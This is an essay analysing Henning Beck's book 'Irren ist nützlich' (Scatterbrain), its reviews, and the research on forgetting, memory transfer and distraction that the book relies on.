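# Henning Beck's "Irren ist nützlich" (Scatterbrain) on brain errors and machine precision

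## The book, its author and its main argument

*Irren ist nützlich* (2017), published in English as *Scatterbrain*, is a popular science book by the German neuroscientist Henning Beck. The title means "to err is useful" and plays on the proverb *Irren ist menschlich* ("to err is human"). The subtitle translates as "Why the brain's weaknesses are our strengths". Beck argues that forgetting, distraction and miscalculation help make people adaptable and inventive, and that computers lack this strength because they are exact.

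Beck was born in 1983. According to London Speaker Bureau's *Dr. Henning Beck*, he studied biochemistry in Tübingen until 2008 and completed a doctorate in neuroscience there in September 2012. He then earned a diploma in project management from the University of California, Berkeley, in spring 2013 and spent some months helping start-ups in Silicon Valley. The author note in the German paperback, *Irren ist nützlich* (2018), mentions only that he worked at Berkeley, which a reader could easily take to mean brain research. He also won the 2012 German championship in science slams, contests in which researchers explain their work to a lay audience. DIGITAL X's *Henning Beck* describes him as a columnist for the business magazine *WirtschaftsWoche*, a weekly guest on the radio station Deutschlandfunk and a speaker on human thinking and artificial intelligence.

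Beck dates the idea behind the book to 2002, before he trained in neuroscience. In *Perfection is the end of the story, the end of progress*, an interview with his Canadian publisher, Greystone Books, he recalls that he told his chemistry teacher on a school excursion that erroneous thinking distinguishes people from perfect machines, and that the teacher agreed.

Carl Hanser Verlag in Munich published the German original, and Goldmann released the paperback in September 2018. Greystone bought the world English rights and, in its announcement *Coming Fall 2019*, gave the subtitle as *How Flaws and Mistakes Help the Brain Succeed*. The hardcover had a bolder subtitle, *How the Mind's Mistakes Make Humans Creative, Innovative, and Successful*, and came out on 8 October 2019, according to Foreword Reviews' *Scatterbrain*. DC Public Library's catalogue entry, *Scatterbrain*, lists Becky L. Crook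 as the translator. An Australian edition, NewSouth's *Scatterbrain*, includes local references.

Fourteen chapters follow the introduction, each on one weakness. The first three deal with memory and learning, and the fourth with blackouts, when the mind goes empty under pressure. The next three cover time, boredom and distraction. Four more cover mental arithmetic, risky decisions, the difficulty of choosing from many options, and prejudice, which Beck treats as a by-product of the search for patterns. The last three are on motivation, creativity and perfectionism. Most of the chapter subtitles, listed in English on Barnes & Noble's page for *Scatterbrain*, pair a failing with a gain, such as being bad at rote learning but better at understanding the world. A few name no upside to the weakness, including those of the blackout chapter, which offers a formula against stage fright, and the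 motivation chapter, which offers advice on inspiring others.

The book has notes citing scientific research, which not every book in the genre does. In the preface to these notes, which the bookseller Lehmanns reproduces, Beck says that the median publication year of the scientific works is 2012 and that about 90 percent of the notes refer to peer-reviewed journals.

### The argument of the introduction

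Beck begins by claiming that the brain is inexact. He calls it a dreamy scatterbrain that is never wholly reliable, a mistake weighing about 1.5 kilos. To show readers this in themselves, he asks them to start with 1,000 and add 10, 1,000, 50, 1,000, 30, 1,000 and 10 in turn. The correct answer is 4,100. Beck gives 5,000 as the tempting answer, though he doesn't say how many people choose it, and he attributes the mistake to decimal places changing position. It presumably happens in the last step, because adding 10 to 4,090 requires carrying into the hundreds, but after so many thousands the next round number that comes to mind is 5,000. In a second test, Beck asks readers to count a row of the letter M, which contains 27.

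Multiplying 35 by 27 is simple on paper, but most people would rather use a calculator. One way to do it is to work out 35 × 20 = 700, remember that while working out 35 × 7 = 245, and add the two to get 945. The same people immediately recognise a song by the German pop singer Helene Fischer, or a relative's face or voice. Beck points out that recognising a particular singer on a stage takes far more computation than the multiplication. If the brain were simply a slow and sloppy calculator, it would do worse at the heavier task, yet it does much better. Beck concludes that the brain is not just less reliable than a computer at sums and counting, but must work by an entirely different method.

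Beck explains that method in the second chapter of *Irren ist nützlich*. A computer stores data in a particular place and fetches them from there, much as a librarian shelves a book and goes back for it. But when someone thinks of their grandmother, the whole network of nerve cells takes on a characteristic pattern of activity, rather than a single "grandmother cell" switching on. The thought consists in that pattern. Beck compares this to an orchestra, where the music is not stored in any one player and the same players can produce an entirely different piece by playing together differently. The comparison is good up to a point, but Beck pushes it too far when he adds that the brain's information is only ever a fleeting state and has no physical storage. In his own first chapter, he describes nerve cells adjusting their connections to make a memory last, and those adjustments remain when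 the thought has gone.

The third step of the argument connects the brain's inexactness to its benefit. Beck uses the example of a tax return. A tidy person files the receipt for a business dinner under one heading and finds it again easily. A brain, he suggests, would throw all the receipts on a heap and mark them in various ways, so the same receipt could help answer whether the restaurant was too expensive, when the dinner took place, or what a colleague liked to eat. Sorting information early makes it easier to find but harder to use for something new. On this view, memory has to stay somewhat loose for people to combine what they know.

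Beck explains this biologically through the hippocampus and memory consolidation. The hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each half of the brain, holds new memories for a time and helps determine which ones last. Beck compares it to a changing room, because the brain tries out a new experience before storing it permanently, much as people try on trousers before buying them. He says this trial lasts from a few seconds to some hours, and that the brain goes over the material again during sleep at the latest. In his view, what matters most is whether the experience is new and promises to be useful. Consolidation is the process by which a new, unstable memory becomes stable over hours or days. Until it is complete, a person can lose the memory more easily. Beck claims that until then the memory can also mix more easily with other things the person is learning, and he bases this on an experiment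 with word lists and key presses.

Beck's second argument for the same conclusion concerns behaviour rather than memory. His neighbour, a boy of about two, stumbles and speaks in fragments, and every failure prompts him to do it differently the next time. Beck writes that only someone who builds mistakes into what they do will ever develop anything new. In the interview with Greystone Books, he describes a mechanism for adults as well. The brain, he says, constantly produces possible actions, some good and some bad, and filters out the bad ones; a careless mistake is a bad one that got through. The filters adjust with experience, but the brain keeps producing possibilities, which Beck credits with keeping people adaptive and creative.

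Beck concludes that anyone who always tries to think as correctly as possible is operating on the level of a computer: efficient, precise and fast, but also uncreative, boring and predictable. People will lose a contest with computers on those terms, and in his view they need not enter it. This argument depends on his definition of creativity. In TÜV NORD's interview *The brain* (2016), published the year before the book, Beck defines creativity as breaking the rules and intelligence as using resources efficiently. A computer can therefore beat people at chess without being creative, while a person who invents a new form of chess is creative even if they play it badly. If creativity means breaking rules and computers are defined as things that follow them, it follows almost by definition that computers cannot be creative.

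The argument seems weakest between its second and third steps. That people recognise songs easily but multiply badly is good evidence that the brain is not a pocket calculator, but it is not evidence that multiplying badly helps them recognise songs. Beck holds two different views of the connection. In the introduction, he claims that error itself makes people superior to computers. In the second chapter, he treats weaknesses in learning as only a drawback of being the best learners in the world. If error causes the strength, removing it would do damage. If it is only a drawback, people would be better off reducing it where they can, and a calculator or a notebook is pure gain. The tax-return example fits the first view, while the addition test fits the second at best.

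### Two kinds of computer program

Beck mostly uses "computer" to mean a machine that carries out instructions. That describes a machine running a hand-written program well. For example, a programmer writes a rule that passengers under twelve pay half fare, and the machine applies it the same way every time. If children are charged full fare, the programmer most likely made a mistake.

Rules of that sort are very hard to write for spotting a cat in a photograph, since cats come in all colours and postures and are often partly hidden. In deep learning, engineers instead set up a network of many layers of simple calculating units, linked by adjustable numbers called weights, and feed it example pictures labelled with the right answers. The network takes in the brightness values of a picture and produces a score for "cat". At first the score is useless. A training procedure measures the error,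 changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, and repeats this with more pictures, often many thousands of them. People write the training procedure but not the rule for recognising cats. Such a network can carry out every multiplication correctly and still be wrong about a picture.

Beck knew about deep learning when he wrote the book. He complained to TÜV NORD that a computer needed tens of thousands of pictures to say with 70 percent probability that it was looking at a cat, whereas his little neighbour had seen a smoke detector once and could name the next one. Psychologists call it fast mapping when someone grasps what a new word or object is after meeting it once. It is fair to be impressed by this, but Beck's complaint is about how many examples a machine needs, and the argument from exactness neither depends on it nor follows from it.

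### The different things Beck calls error

Beck uses "error", "mistake" and "weakness" for whatever keeps a brain from working like a flawless machine. He applies these words to at least five different things in the introduction, the opening chapter and his interviews.

| What happens | An example from Beck | The benefit he sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost detail | Forgetting a name, or most of the morning's newspaper | Memories stay loose enough to recombine |
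| Wandering attention | A phone message interrupts work; thoughts drift on a walk with the dog | Ideas come in from outside the task |
| Misjudgement | Turning up late after misreading the time | People can jump quickly from memory to memory |
| Wrong answer | 5,000 instead of 4,100 | None in the answer itself; the slip comes with a ready supply of possible actions |
| Trial and error | A toddler learning to walk | Each failure leads to a different attempt |

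These are quite easy to tell apart. Someone who forgets the wording of a news report but remembers its point has made no error, and Beck himself says that much of what people seem to forget is still there and only temporarily out of reach. Trial and error needs a good deal of accuracy, because a toddler who could not tell falling from walking would learn nothing from either. Breaking a rule on purpose, which is what Beck means by creativity, is not an error, and inventing a new kind of chess does not mean playing the old one badly.

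An experiment in which forgetting a list helps with a later task would support Beck's claim about lost detail, but it would not show that getting a sum wrong is useful.

### The limits Beck sets

Beck writes in the introduction that most, though not all, of the supposed disadvantages in thinking conceal an advantage, and that not every error has something good about it. He recalls his chemistry teacher reciting a rhyme about growing wise through mistakes, just before the teacher lit silver acetylide, an explosive, and blew a hole in the schoolyard. In a postscript, Beck adds that typing errors are fine too, in the right dose.

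Beck also qualifies his defence of errors in interviews. "I don't call for errors and flaws all the time", he told Greystone Books. In Munich Re's *The brain works with 20 watts*, he distinguishes between driving a car, where people need to follow the rules of the road, and designing a new one, where they have to be ready to disregard rules. He says distraction helps creative thought, but he warned TÜV NORD that people make more mistakes the more they switch between tasks, and recommended spending two hours on one topic without a smartphone. He continued to write about harmful errors after the book, and London Speaker Bureau lists a 2023 book of his on thinking errors that prevent sensible decisions, in politics and in everyone.

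The introduction does not explain how to tell useful errors from others in advance. "The right dose" does not help someone decide whether to put the phone in a drawer. The contrast between driving and designing is more useful because it ties the value of a mistake to the task and the consequences of failure, but it also makes the thesis much narrower than the book's title suggests.

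## What reviewers praised and criticised

Most reviewers of the English edition liked *Scatterbrain* and repeated its thesis without asking whether it was true. The main exception is the psychologist Nick Haslam, whose review ran in the March 2020 issue of *Australian Book Review*.

Haslam calls the book a fine example of popular neuroscience. He finds the science lucid, credits Beck with a gift for analogies, and thinks the steady use of recent research saves the book from being airport non-fiction. He also likes the translation and the tone, which he thinks stays just on the right side of corny. His objections concern the conclusions Beck draws from the science and how Beck packages it.

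### The Panglossian charge

Haslam calls Beck's conclusions "almost Panglossian", after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists through every disaster that all is for the best. Haslam means that Beck writes as if every mental frailty were a strength, or at least the side effect of one. In Beck's account, stereotyping shows that the brain looks for patterns, boredom shows the value of daydreaming, and distraction by a smartphone shows curiosity.

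In Beck's defence, he says that not every error has something good about it, and two of his chapter subtitles are consistent with that. In the subtitle of the chapter on prejudice, he promises to explain how prejudices harm people and how to avoid the traps, so Haslam's summary of that chapter may be a little unfair. In the subtitle of the chapter on blackouts, he offers a formula against stage fright, which would make little sense if he thought going blank in front of an audience was a good thing.

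The caveat has little effect in the opening chapter, though. Beck notes there that the brain filters out even undoubtedly useful information, such as a newspaper article someone has just read, and then declares this to be the brain's real strength. He also cites a study in which people could hardly remember where the fire extinguishers were. He calls their location important, yet a few lines later he explains such lapses as details sacrificed for the bigger picture, which would not help much in a fire. Perhaps a memory that drops such details still works better overall, but forgetting the extinguishers is then a drawback that Beck does not acknowledge.

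Haslam's qualification about side effects applies here, since someone can believe that back pain is a side effect of walking upright without believing that it is good. Beck makes the same modest kind of claim when he treats poor rote learning as a side effect of the brain's ability to understand the world, so "Panglossian" is too strong. The word fits the introduction better, where he calls it a great thing that people turn up late because they misjudge the time.

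### Breadth, missing strengths and mixed purposes

Haslam thinks Beck covers too many topics too quickly, and would have preferred more depth and a more structured order. The chapters in the German paperback average about 22 pages. The chapter on forgetting, which is central to much of the argument, is the shortest at 16 pages, and it also covers the Apple logo, the first day at school, electric shocks, tax returns and advice on taking breaks. Beck does need some breadth, because his claim is about *most* mental weaknesses and a close study of one couldn't support it. But a wide survey supports the claim only if the argument in each chapter is convincing on its own.

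Haslam says that the chapters vary substantially in whether they show a strength behind the weakness or only document the weakness. He doesn't name the chapters that fall short, but the one on blackouts is probably among them, judging by its subtitle. This objection seems to conflict with the Panglossian charge, because an author who finds no strength behind some weaknesses is hardly claiming that all of them are strengths. The two criticisms are compatible if the charge is against Beck's general conclusion about the brain as a whole, which only some of the chapters support.

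Haslam also finds it unclear whether the book is an owner's manual for the brain, a self-improvement guide or an argument about human rationality. This criticism has some basis in the introduction. On its first page, Beck warns readers not to expect to think faster or with more concentration. Five pages later, he writes that understanding the brain's weaknesses helps people concentrate better at the right moment.

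These purposes need different evidence. For example, Beck recommends pauses between bouts of news. He reads the paper at breakfast, then lets himself be slightly bored on the train instead of taking out his phone. As advice, this only has to work. It might work because fewer new items compete for attention, which is part of the reason Beck gives. But if that is why it works, it isn't evidence that forgetting is a strength.

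### Psychology presented as neuroscience

Haslam also complains that Beck, like other authors in the genre, presents a large amount of old-fashioned psychology as neuroscience. He estimates that perhaps half of the science in the book is research on mind and behaviour that makes no reference to brain processes.

The share is higher in the first chapter, where Beck cites seven studies. Four concern memory for familiar things (the Apple logo, fire extinguishers, keyboards and road signs). Another found that small electric shocks improved people's memory for pictures they had seen earlier, and a sixth is the experiment with word lists and key presses. The seventh, on how the brain suppresses side details when people recall an event, is the only one for which Beck reports anything about brain activity. He cites no source for the chapter's most neuroscientific passage, which describes the hippocampus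 as a changing room. This is only one short chapter of fourteen, but it suggests that Haslam's estimate is generous.

How much the label "neuroscience" matters depends on the claim. An experiment on whether forgetting a list helps people with a later task doesn't need a brain scanner, because behaviour is the right thing to measure. The label is a bigger problem for Beck's contrast with computers. He says that brains work by an entirely different method, and to support that he needs the evidence about brains that the label leads readers to expect. The finding that people can't draw a logo reveals very little about method, since a machine that works quite differently could fail at the same drawing.

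Haslam is right that the genre has a wider problem with brain talk. A reviewer in Scientific American made a related complaint about a book by Daniel Levitin, who repeatedly told readers that certain brain regions are "involved in" certain kinds of behaviour. The reviewer said this means only that the brain activity and the behaviour tend to occur at about the same time, and called the problem "brain overclaim syndrome", a term from Stephen Morse, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. Levitin read too much into brain data, whereas Beck presents none in most of his first chapter.

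### Brain regions as little people

Haslam also says that Beck sometimes lapses into "homuncular" language, which explains the mind by putting a small thinker inside the head. Saying that a part of the brain "decides" something doesn't explain how the brain makes decisions. Haslam compares Beck's brain regions to tiny people wrestling for control inside the skull, much like the Superego or the Inner Child. He considers this a special problem for anyone trying to explain how thoughts and actions arise from a single, integrated brain.

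The first chapter has a slightly different fault. The only region whose job Beck describes there is the hippocampus, which he compares to a changing room, not a person. He treats the whole brain as a single homunculus, which explains no more than several would. His brain is lazy, doesn't want to answer certain questions, and after an hour on a dull motorway has decided to forget most of the trip. Much of this is joking, but it hides a gap in the explanation. Somebody in a changing room has to judge whether the trousers fit, and Beck names the standards a memory has to meet but not the process that applies them.

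Beck's orchestra comparison in the second chapter is a much better answer. The orchestra has no conductor. Its players keep together by listening to one another, as nerve cells do through synapses, and someone who hears only one viola learns very little about the piece. The players are still people, but each does so little that nobody is tempted to credit any one of them with the thinking. Beck could have described the sorting of memories in the same way.

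### Mangion's charge of contradiction

April Mangion (2020), in *Finding patterns*, a review for the British magazine *The Psychologist*, writes that a book rarely argues two contradictory views with such conviction, namely that the brain is amazing and that it is utterly useless. Mangion, then a trainee counselling psychologist, seems to mean this largely as a compliment. Mangion praises the neuroscience coverage as up to date and comprehensive, and compares reading the book to sitting in an engaging lecture.

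Mangion's own summary removes most of the contradiction, since a brain can be very good at finding patterns and bad at calculation. Mangion puts pattern-finding at the centre of the book, as the ability that lets the brain settle what to remember and what to forget. In the same summary, people struggle with calculation because the brain did not develop for it.

Mangion says that Beck presents both removing distractions and being distracted as beneficial, and recommends having choices but not too many. The advice about choices is ordinary moderation, but the advice about distraction is harder to defend, as Beck's opening pages show. In the introduction he calls it a great thing that people let their phones distract them. In the first chapter he warns that someone constantly bombarded with messages will eventually notice only that the phone is buzzing, and no longer take in what the message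 is about.

Beck could reply that letting the mind wander on a train is useful but incoming messages are not, or that distraction helps at some stages of a task and hurts at others. Both replies would be sensible, but either would make the phone a poor example of a helpful distraction.

Mangion also reports Beck's closing opinion that intelligence is increasing while creativity is decreasing, and links the decline to a modern life that ignores how the brain naturally works. This raises a problem that Mangion does not pursue. People's brains are presumably about as forgetful and error-prone as they were a few decades ago. If creativity is still falling, then an error-prone brain is not enough to make people creative, and much must depend on how they live and work.

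### Shorter reviews and endorsements

The July 2019 review in Publishers Weekly is entirely favourable. The reviewer calls the book delightful, illuminating and a joy to read, and treats as settled Beck's claim that imperfection gives rise to new ideas. In *How the Mind's Mistakes Make Humans Creative, Innovative, and Successful*, a review for Foreword Reviews, Rebecca Foster enjoys the lively style and the tests readers can try on themselves. Foster's one complaint is that the colloquial English is occasionally shaky, as when the book calls the brain's behaviour "really annoying and dumb". Foreword says it recommends only books it loves, so its approval is weaker evidence of quality than approval from an outlet that also prints bad reviews.

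Endorsements are even weaker evidence, because publishers print them to sell the book. NewSouth lists them alongside an extract from Publishers Weekly, which makes them easy to mistake for reviews. The psychologist Adam Grant says Beck will convince readers that forgetting helps them remember. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and the radio presenter Robyn Williams both call the book a user's guide to the brain, which is one of the three things Haslam could not decide between. Zach Schonbrun, who wrote *The Performance Cortex*, praises Beck for showing how the nervous system fails people and how to avoid the worst slips, although this is nearly the reverse of Beck's thesis.

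Extracts from reviews can mislead too. Barnes & Noble and the Canadian book site 49th Shelf both quote Mangion's line that the book is the perfect explanation for one's achievements and an excellent excuse for one's mishaps, but leave out the remark about contradictory views two sentences earlier.

All of these reviews are of the translation, so they don't show how German readers received the original in 2017. Hanser's page for *Hirnrissig* carries praise from German broadcasters and the magazine *Gehirn und Geist*, but it is for that earlier book, Beck's 2014 collection of myths about the brain.

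### The comparison with computers

The publishers make more of the computer comparison than most of the reviewers do. In its description of the book, NewSouth presents brain freezes as proof that humans are superior to computers and AI. Hanser adds in the German e-book's description that AI will not achieve human creativity even in 100 years. Mangion and Foster don't discuss computers. The Publishers Weekly reviewer comes closest, quoting Beck's remark that human thought is unique in not being flawless and exact, but doesn't ask whether machines are flawless and exact.

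Haslam opens and closes his review by comparing people with machines. People once defined themselves against animals, he writes, and took pride in being more rational. The philosopher Joseph de Maistre thought that the concept of number separated man from beast. Now that phones calculate extremely fast and beat the best chess players, people look for something else that machines lack, and settle on emotion, imagination, creativity and error itself. Haslam sees *Scatterbrain* as part of this search and expects it to reassure readers who feel threatened by computers.

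The introduction fits his description well. Beck moves the test there from playing chess well to losing interest in it. He says it is neither creative nor worrying when computers beat people at chess or Go, but he would start to worry if a computer made mistakes and then announced that chess was boring and it would rather play World of Warcraft.

Haslam's history explains why people might want to believe Beck, but Beck could still be right. Haslam ends his review by reporting Beck's view that computers are fast but stupid rule-followers, without testing it. His history still gives a reason for caution. If people redraw the line between human and machine abilities whenever a machine crosses it, Beck's line may mainly reflect what machines could not yet do in 2017, when he drew it.

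## Do forgetting and distraction help people think?

Beck makes his most detailed case for a useful weakness in his chapter on forgetting. He says the brain keeps only some of the new memories it tests in the hippocampus, because nerve cells use energy when they make long-term changes to their connections. Recalling a memory then removes more of its detail. Whenever someone thinks back to their first day at school, the brain suppresses side details that compete with the main memory, until little remains except a picture or two and the knowledge that it was a great day. Beck thinks people build new knowledge from the memories that are still unstable enough to mix.

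"Forgetting" has more than one meaning here. Beck compares much of what people seem to forget to boxes in a cellar that they can't locate exactly but can dig out when needed. If such a memory proves useful, though, the benefit comes from having kept it. For forgetting itself to help, people would have to do something better because they had lost information. Of the experiments Beck cites in the chapter, only the one with word lists and key presses comes close to showing this.

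### Details that may never have reached memory

In *The Apple of the mind's eye*, Blake, Nazarian and Castel (2015) asked 85 students in Los Angeles to draw the Apple logo from memory. They scored each drawing on 14 features, such as the side of the bite and the direction of the leaf. One student got all 14 right. The students then tried to pick the real logo from a set of eight similar versions, and 47 percent succeeded, compared with the 12.5 percent expected from guessing.

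The experiment doesn't support Beck's conclusion that the more often people see something, the weaker their memory of it becomes. Blake and colleagues didn't vary how often people saw the logo, and students who used only Apple products drew it slightly better than the others, scoring about 8 out of 14 compared with 7, though this could be chance. They suggest that people stop paying attention to the details of a very familiar logo. If so, people never memorized many of the details, so they couldn't have forgotten them.

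They add that an efficient memory would have no need to store such details. This interpretation is plausible, but they did not measure whether students with a vaguer memory of the logo were better at anything else.

The figure of one in 85 also seems unusually low. When Iancu and Iancu (2017) repeated the test with 198 students in Romania for *Recall and Recognition on Minimalism*, 37 (about 19 percent) drew every feature correctly. A third of the Californian students had given the apple a stem, which the logo lacks, but almost none of the Romanians did. Most of the Romanian students still failed, so the basic finding holds up.

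Missing detail can also do some harm. Whatley, Schwartz and colleagues (2023), in *Memory, metamemory, and false memory for features of the Apple logo*, showed 115 students either the real logo or one with the bite on the wrong side for six seconds, while asking them about something else. Shortly afterwards, 92 percent of the students who had seen the real logo chose a version with the bite on the correct side, compared with 76 percent of those who had seen the altered one. A vague memory seems to be easier to distort, though the effect may fade within minutes and mistaking a logo does little harm. Beck mentions this only in a joke about counterfeiters having an easy time.

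### Recall and the memories that compete with it

There is much more research on Beck's claim that recalling one thing weakens another. *Does retrieving a memory insulate it against memory inhibition?* describes the standard experiment. People learn pairs such as food–bread and food–cherry, then practise recalling only "bread". Later they find "cherry" harder to recall than words from categories they haven't practised. Psychologists call this retrieval-induced forgetting. *Tracing memory suppression and transformation* (Nair and Reddy, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found it across many materials and procedures. It happens in rats too, and in *A retrieval-specific mechanism of adaptive forgetting in the mammalian brain* the effect seemed undiminished after 24 hours.

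Researchers disagree about why this forgetting happens. The brain may suppress "cherry", or the strengthened "bread" may interfere with recalling it. Beck presents active suppression as a laboratory finding, and his description fits a brain-imaging study that Maria Wimber and colleagues published in 2015. Potter, Huszar and Huber examined that study in detail in *Does inhibition cause forgetting after selective retrieval?* (2018).

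Wimber's participants linked each cue word with two pictures, for example "sand" with Marilyn Monroe and later with a hat. In the scanner they saw three-quarters of the words again, four times each, and tried to visualise only the first picture. Over the four rounds, their brain activity grew more like the pattern for Monroe and less like the pattern for the hat. Afterwards they tried to tell each picture from a very similar one. They did worse on the competing pictures, such as the hat, than on comparable pictures whose cue words they hadn't practised.

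To attribute the forgetting to suppression, Wimber's team needed to show that people forgot the suppressed pictures more than the ones they had been strengthening. They found this difference, but their analysis counted every missed answer as wrong. Someone who remembers nothing can still get half the answers right by guessing between two pictures, so scoring a miss as zero treats it as worse than having no memory. Misses made up under 5 percent of the trials, but they were unevenly spread. When Potter and colleagues left them out, or scored them at 50 percent, the difference was no longer reliable. They then ran the memory part of the experiment twice more and found no forgetting.

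This removes much of the support for the claim that suppression causes the forgetting, but it doesn't refute retrieval-induced forgetting in general or the brain-activity result, which they did not try to repeat. A systematic review from August 2026, *Mechanisms of Forgetting*, finds considerable evidence that active suppression plays some part, but no direct comparison with rival explanations such as decay and interference.

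Beck also goes far beyond this experiment when he applies it to the first day at school. The hat was a separate picture that shared a cue word with the Monroe picture, not a minor detail of it. Research on eyewitnesses is closer to what Beck describes, because the lost details belong to the same event. Nair and Reddy report that when people practise recalling some details of a crime, they become worse at recalling others. A witness whom the police question repeatedly about a suspect's face may later remember less about who else was in the room. Those details fade because nobody asked about them, whether or not they matter. Recall sharpens whatever the person keeps recalling, which may not be the important message, contrary to what Beck assumes.

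### Unstable memories and learning transfer

Beck uses an experiment with electric shocks to explain how information can become important after people first encounter it. Participants looked at pictures of animals and tools. A few minutes later they saw more of both, and received a small shock only with the animals. The next day they had better memory for the animals that came with shocks, and also for animals they had seen before the shocks began. Beck probably means the experiment of this design that Joseph Dunsmoor and colleagues published in 2015.

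The result fits the idea that the brain holds information provisionally, since a later event affected what participants remembered. But the improvement was in remembering, and nothing in Beck's account of the experiment suggests that participants gained anything from the pictures they forgot.

In the study with word lists and key presses, unlike the others, researchers measured both a loss and a gain in the same people. Beck's description matches work that Mosha and Robertson published in 2016. Participants memorised 12 words from four categories, such as furniture and vegetables, and then learned a sequence of key presses. Each category corresponded to one key. For some people, the categories and keys followed the same order, so a list running furniture, transport, vegetable went with keys 1, 2, 3. Although nobody told them about the match, they learned the keys better than people whose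 list had a different order. Learning the keys first also helped people learn a matching word list.

This is learning transfer. In a later article, *Memory instability as a gateway to generalization*, Robertson (2018) says that the more of the word list people forgot, the more learning they transferred to the keys. Beck reports that in a test twelve hours later, people who had forgotten more of the words did better on the keys. He concludes that forgetting is a means to an end.

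The correlation alone can't establish that, and Robertson offers two possible explanations for it. In the first, forgetting produces the benefit, because a memory that has lost the details specific to one situation is easier to apply to others. In the second, the instability of new memories produces both the forgetting and the benefit. While two new memories are unstable, they share some nerve cells, so the brain can pick out what they have in common, but each memory can also damage the other. Someone who learns badminton soon after tennis might lose some of their tennis and still become better at racquet sports in general.

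Robertson favours instability, and I think the evidence in his article points that way too.

When Mosha and Robertson made the first memory stable before the second task, the transfer disappeared. Transfer also appears immediately after learning, so the words people forgot over the next twelve hours can hardly have caused it. If forgetting is a side effect, people would be better off without it, provided they could keep the overlap between memories. Robertson also mentions the possibility that new memories are unstable only because the brain needs time to make the proteins that stabilise them.

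The University of Glasgow, where Robertson works, announced the study under the title *Forgetting is key to learning*, but the researchers make a different claim in the announcement, about instability.

Robertson's explanation is also hard to reconcile with the shock experiment. He predicts that fear reduces transfer because it helps stabilise memories, though he says there is very little direct evidence for this yet. If he is right, the shocks that made Beck's "bookmarks" would also have made those memories harder to combine with anything else.

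More basically, the transfer itself may not be reliable. In *Generalisation between motor and declarative memory sequences*, Thong, Hendrikse and colleagues (2026) repeated the main part of the experiment with 125 adults in Melbourne, using a plan registered in advance. They measured skill by how much faster people pressed the keys in the repeating sequence than in random order. People who had learned a matching word list were 73 milliseconds faster, and those who had learned a non-matching list were 59 milliseconds faster, a difference well within chance. When they tested transfer from keys to words, the matching group did slightly worse, if anything.

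The two key sequences were probably not equally difficult, which Thong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. But the people with matching word lists had the sequence that seemed easier, which should have helped them. The study was large enough to detect an effect as large as the original, but it could have missed a much smaller one. Participants also spent the ten-minute break after the word list repeating numbers backwards, whereas the original paper does not describe what people did during the break.

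Thong and colleagues left out the twelve-hour retest, so they did not check the correlation with forgetting. But if a matching order doesn't help people learn, there is no transfer for forgetting to explain. Other researchers have found links between memories for words and for movements, and Robertson cites separate evidence that skills transfer better after short practice than after long. The general idea may still be right, but the experiment Beck relies on is now weak evidence for it.

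### A theory of useful forgetting

In 2017, the year Beck's book came out, the neuroscientists Blake Richards and Paul Frankland argued more generally that memory exists to help people make good decisions, and that keeping an exact record of the past is often a poor way to do so. Forgetting helps by removing outdated information and by stopping people from relying too heavily on the details of single events. They drew partly on machine learning, where engineers sometimes add randomness during training to prevent a similar overreliance on particular examples.

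Suppose someone waits 10, 12 and 8 minutes for coffee on three visits to a café, and 30 minutes on the fourth because a pipe has burst. If they expect the next wait to match the last one, they will predict 30 minutes. Forgetting the fourth visit would lead them to predict 10 minutes, the average of the other three, which will probably be closer.

The theory supports Beck's conclusion better than most of the experiments in his chapter do, but the café example shows its limit. A customer who remembers all four visits, and the reason for the long one, will also predict 10 minutes, and will know what to expect if the pipe bursts again. Giving the odd case little weight helps, and forgetting it is only one way to do that. Forgetting is most useful when someone can't tell which cases are odd, or when keeping and searching through all of them would take too much effort.

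It also matters which visit the customer forgets. According to Beck, the brain keeps what is new and clearly different from earlier experience, so the visit with the burst pipe is the most likely to stay in memory while the three ordinary ones fade. The customer would then remember 30 minutes best, which is a poor basis for predicting the next visit. Beck could answer that the ordinary visits leave a general impression of the café even when the customer can't recall any of them. That seems right, but the impression then has to form before the details are forgotten, and forgetting them afterwards adds nothing to it.

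A later theory, which Neuroscience News covered, holds that different parts of the brain handle remembering details and generalising. The researchers used a model of neural networks to argue that moving every memory from the hippocampus into the cortex, the brain's outer layer, could make people worse at generalising. They propose that memories consolidate in the cortex only when this helps with new situations. On this view, people can generalise well without losing the details altogether, because the brain is selective about where it consolidates memories.

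### Breaks, daydreams and ringing phones

Beck advises readers to take breaks. He says that people learn in the pauses between periods of learning, much as athletes get fitter while they recover from training. He also compares his brain after reading the morning paper to his stomach digesting muesli. He says current research clearly shows that people need breaks, but he cites none at that point.

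Beck's advice may well be good, but it doesn't follow from the benefit he claims for unstable memories. Robertson reports that a gap long enough for consolidation prevents transfer between the two tasks, so someone who wanted to mix two new memories would do better to form them close together. A quiet train journey is too short to make much difference either way, since memories stay unstable for hours.

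Beck's defence of distraction is also most plausible when it concerns breaks. In the introduction, he makes the broad claim that being easily distracted helps people think creatively, so that a mind open to interruption is also open to inspiration. He is more careful in the subtitle of the chapter on distraction, where he promises to explain *which* interruptions make people more creative. In interviews, his examples are mostly of mind wandering during easy, familiar activities. He told Munich Re that letting the mind drift while cycling, hiking or cooking is extremely powerful if the person has been thinking about a problem beforehand. In *Good ideas are always a little uncomfortable*, an interview with Zinn (2025), he added showering and driving, and quoted Louis Pasteur's remark that chance favours the prepared mind.

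The best-known experiment suggesting that distraction helps people think appears in *Inspired by Distraction*, a 2012 paper by Benjamin Baird, Jonathan Schooler and colleagues. They asked 145 people to think of unusual uses for everyday objects. One group then continued without a break, while the other three spent 12 minutes resting, doing a demanding memory task or doing an easy task that left room for daydreaming. Afterwards everyone tried the same objects again, along with some new ones. The easy-task group improved by about 40 percent on the repeated objects, while the other groups did not reliably improve. The easy task gave no advantage on new objects.

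That last result agrees with Beck's condition that people need to have worked on the problem first. But the researchers varied the task, not the amount of daydreaming. People reported more mind wandering during the easy task than during the demanding one, but the resting group, which presumably also had plenty of opportunity to daydream, did not improve.

Later attempts to find the effect have mostly failed. Bridget Smeekens and Michael Kane (2016), in *Working Memory Capacity, Mind Wandering, and Creative Cognition*, interrupted people during the interval to ask what they were thinking about. Across three studies, those whose minds wandered more did not come up with more creative answers afterwards. Samuel Murray and colleagues (2021), in *What Are the Benefits of Mind Wandering to Creativity?*, tried to reproduce Baird's result in two studies and found no evidence that mind wandering during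 the interval helped. People may still have good ideas in the shower, but they also spend a lot of time there thinking of nothing useful, and they are less likely to remember that.

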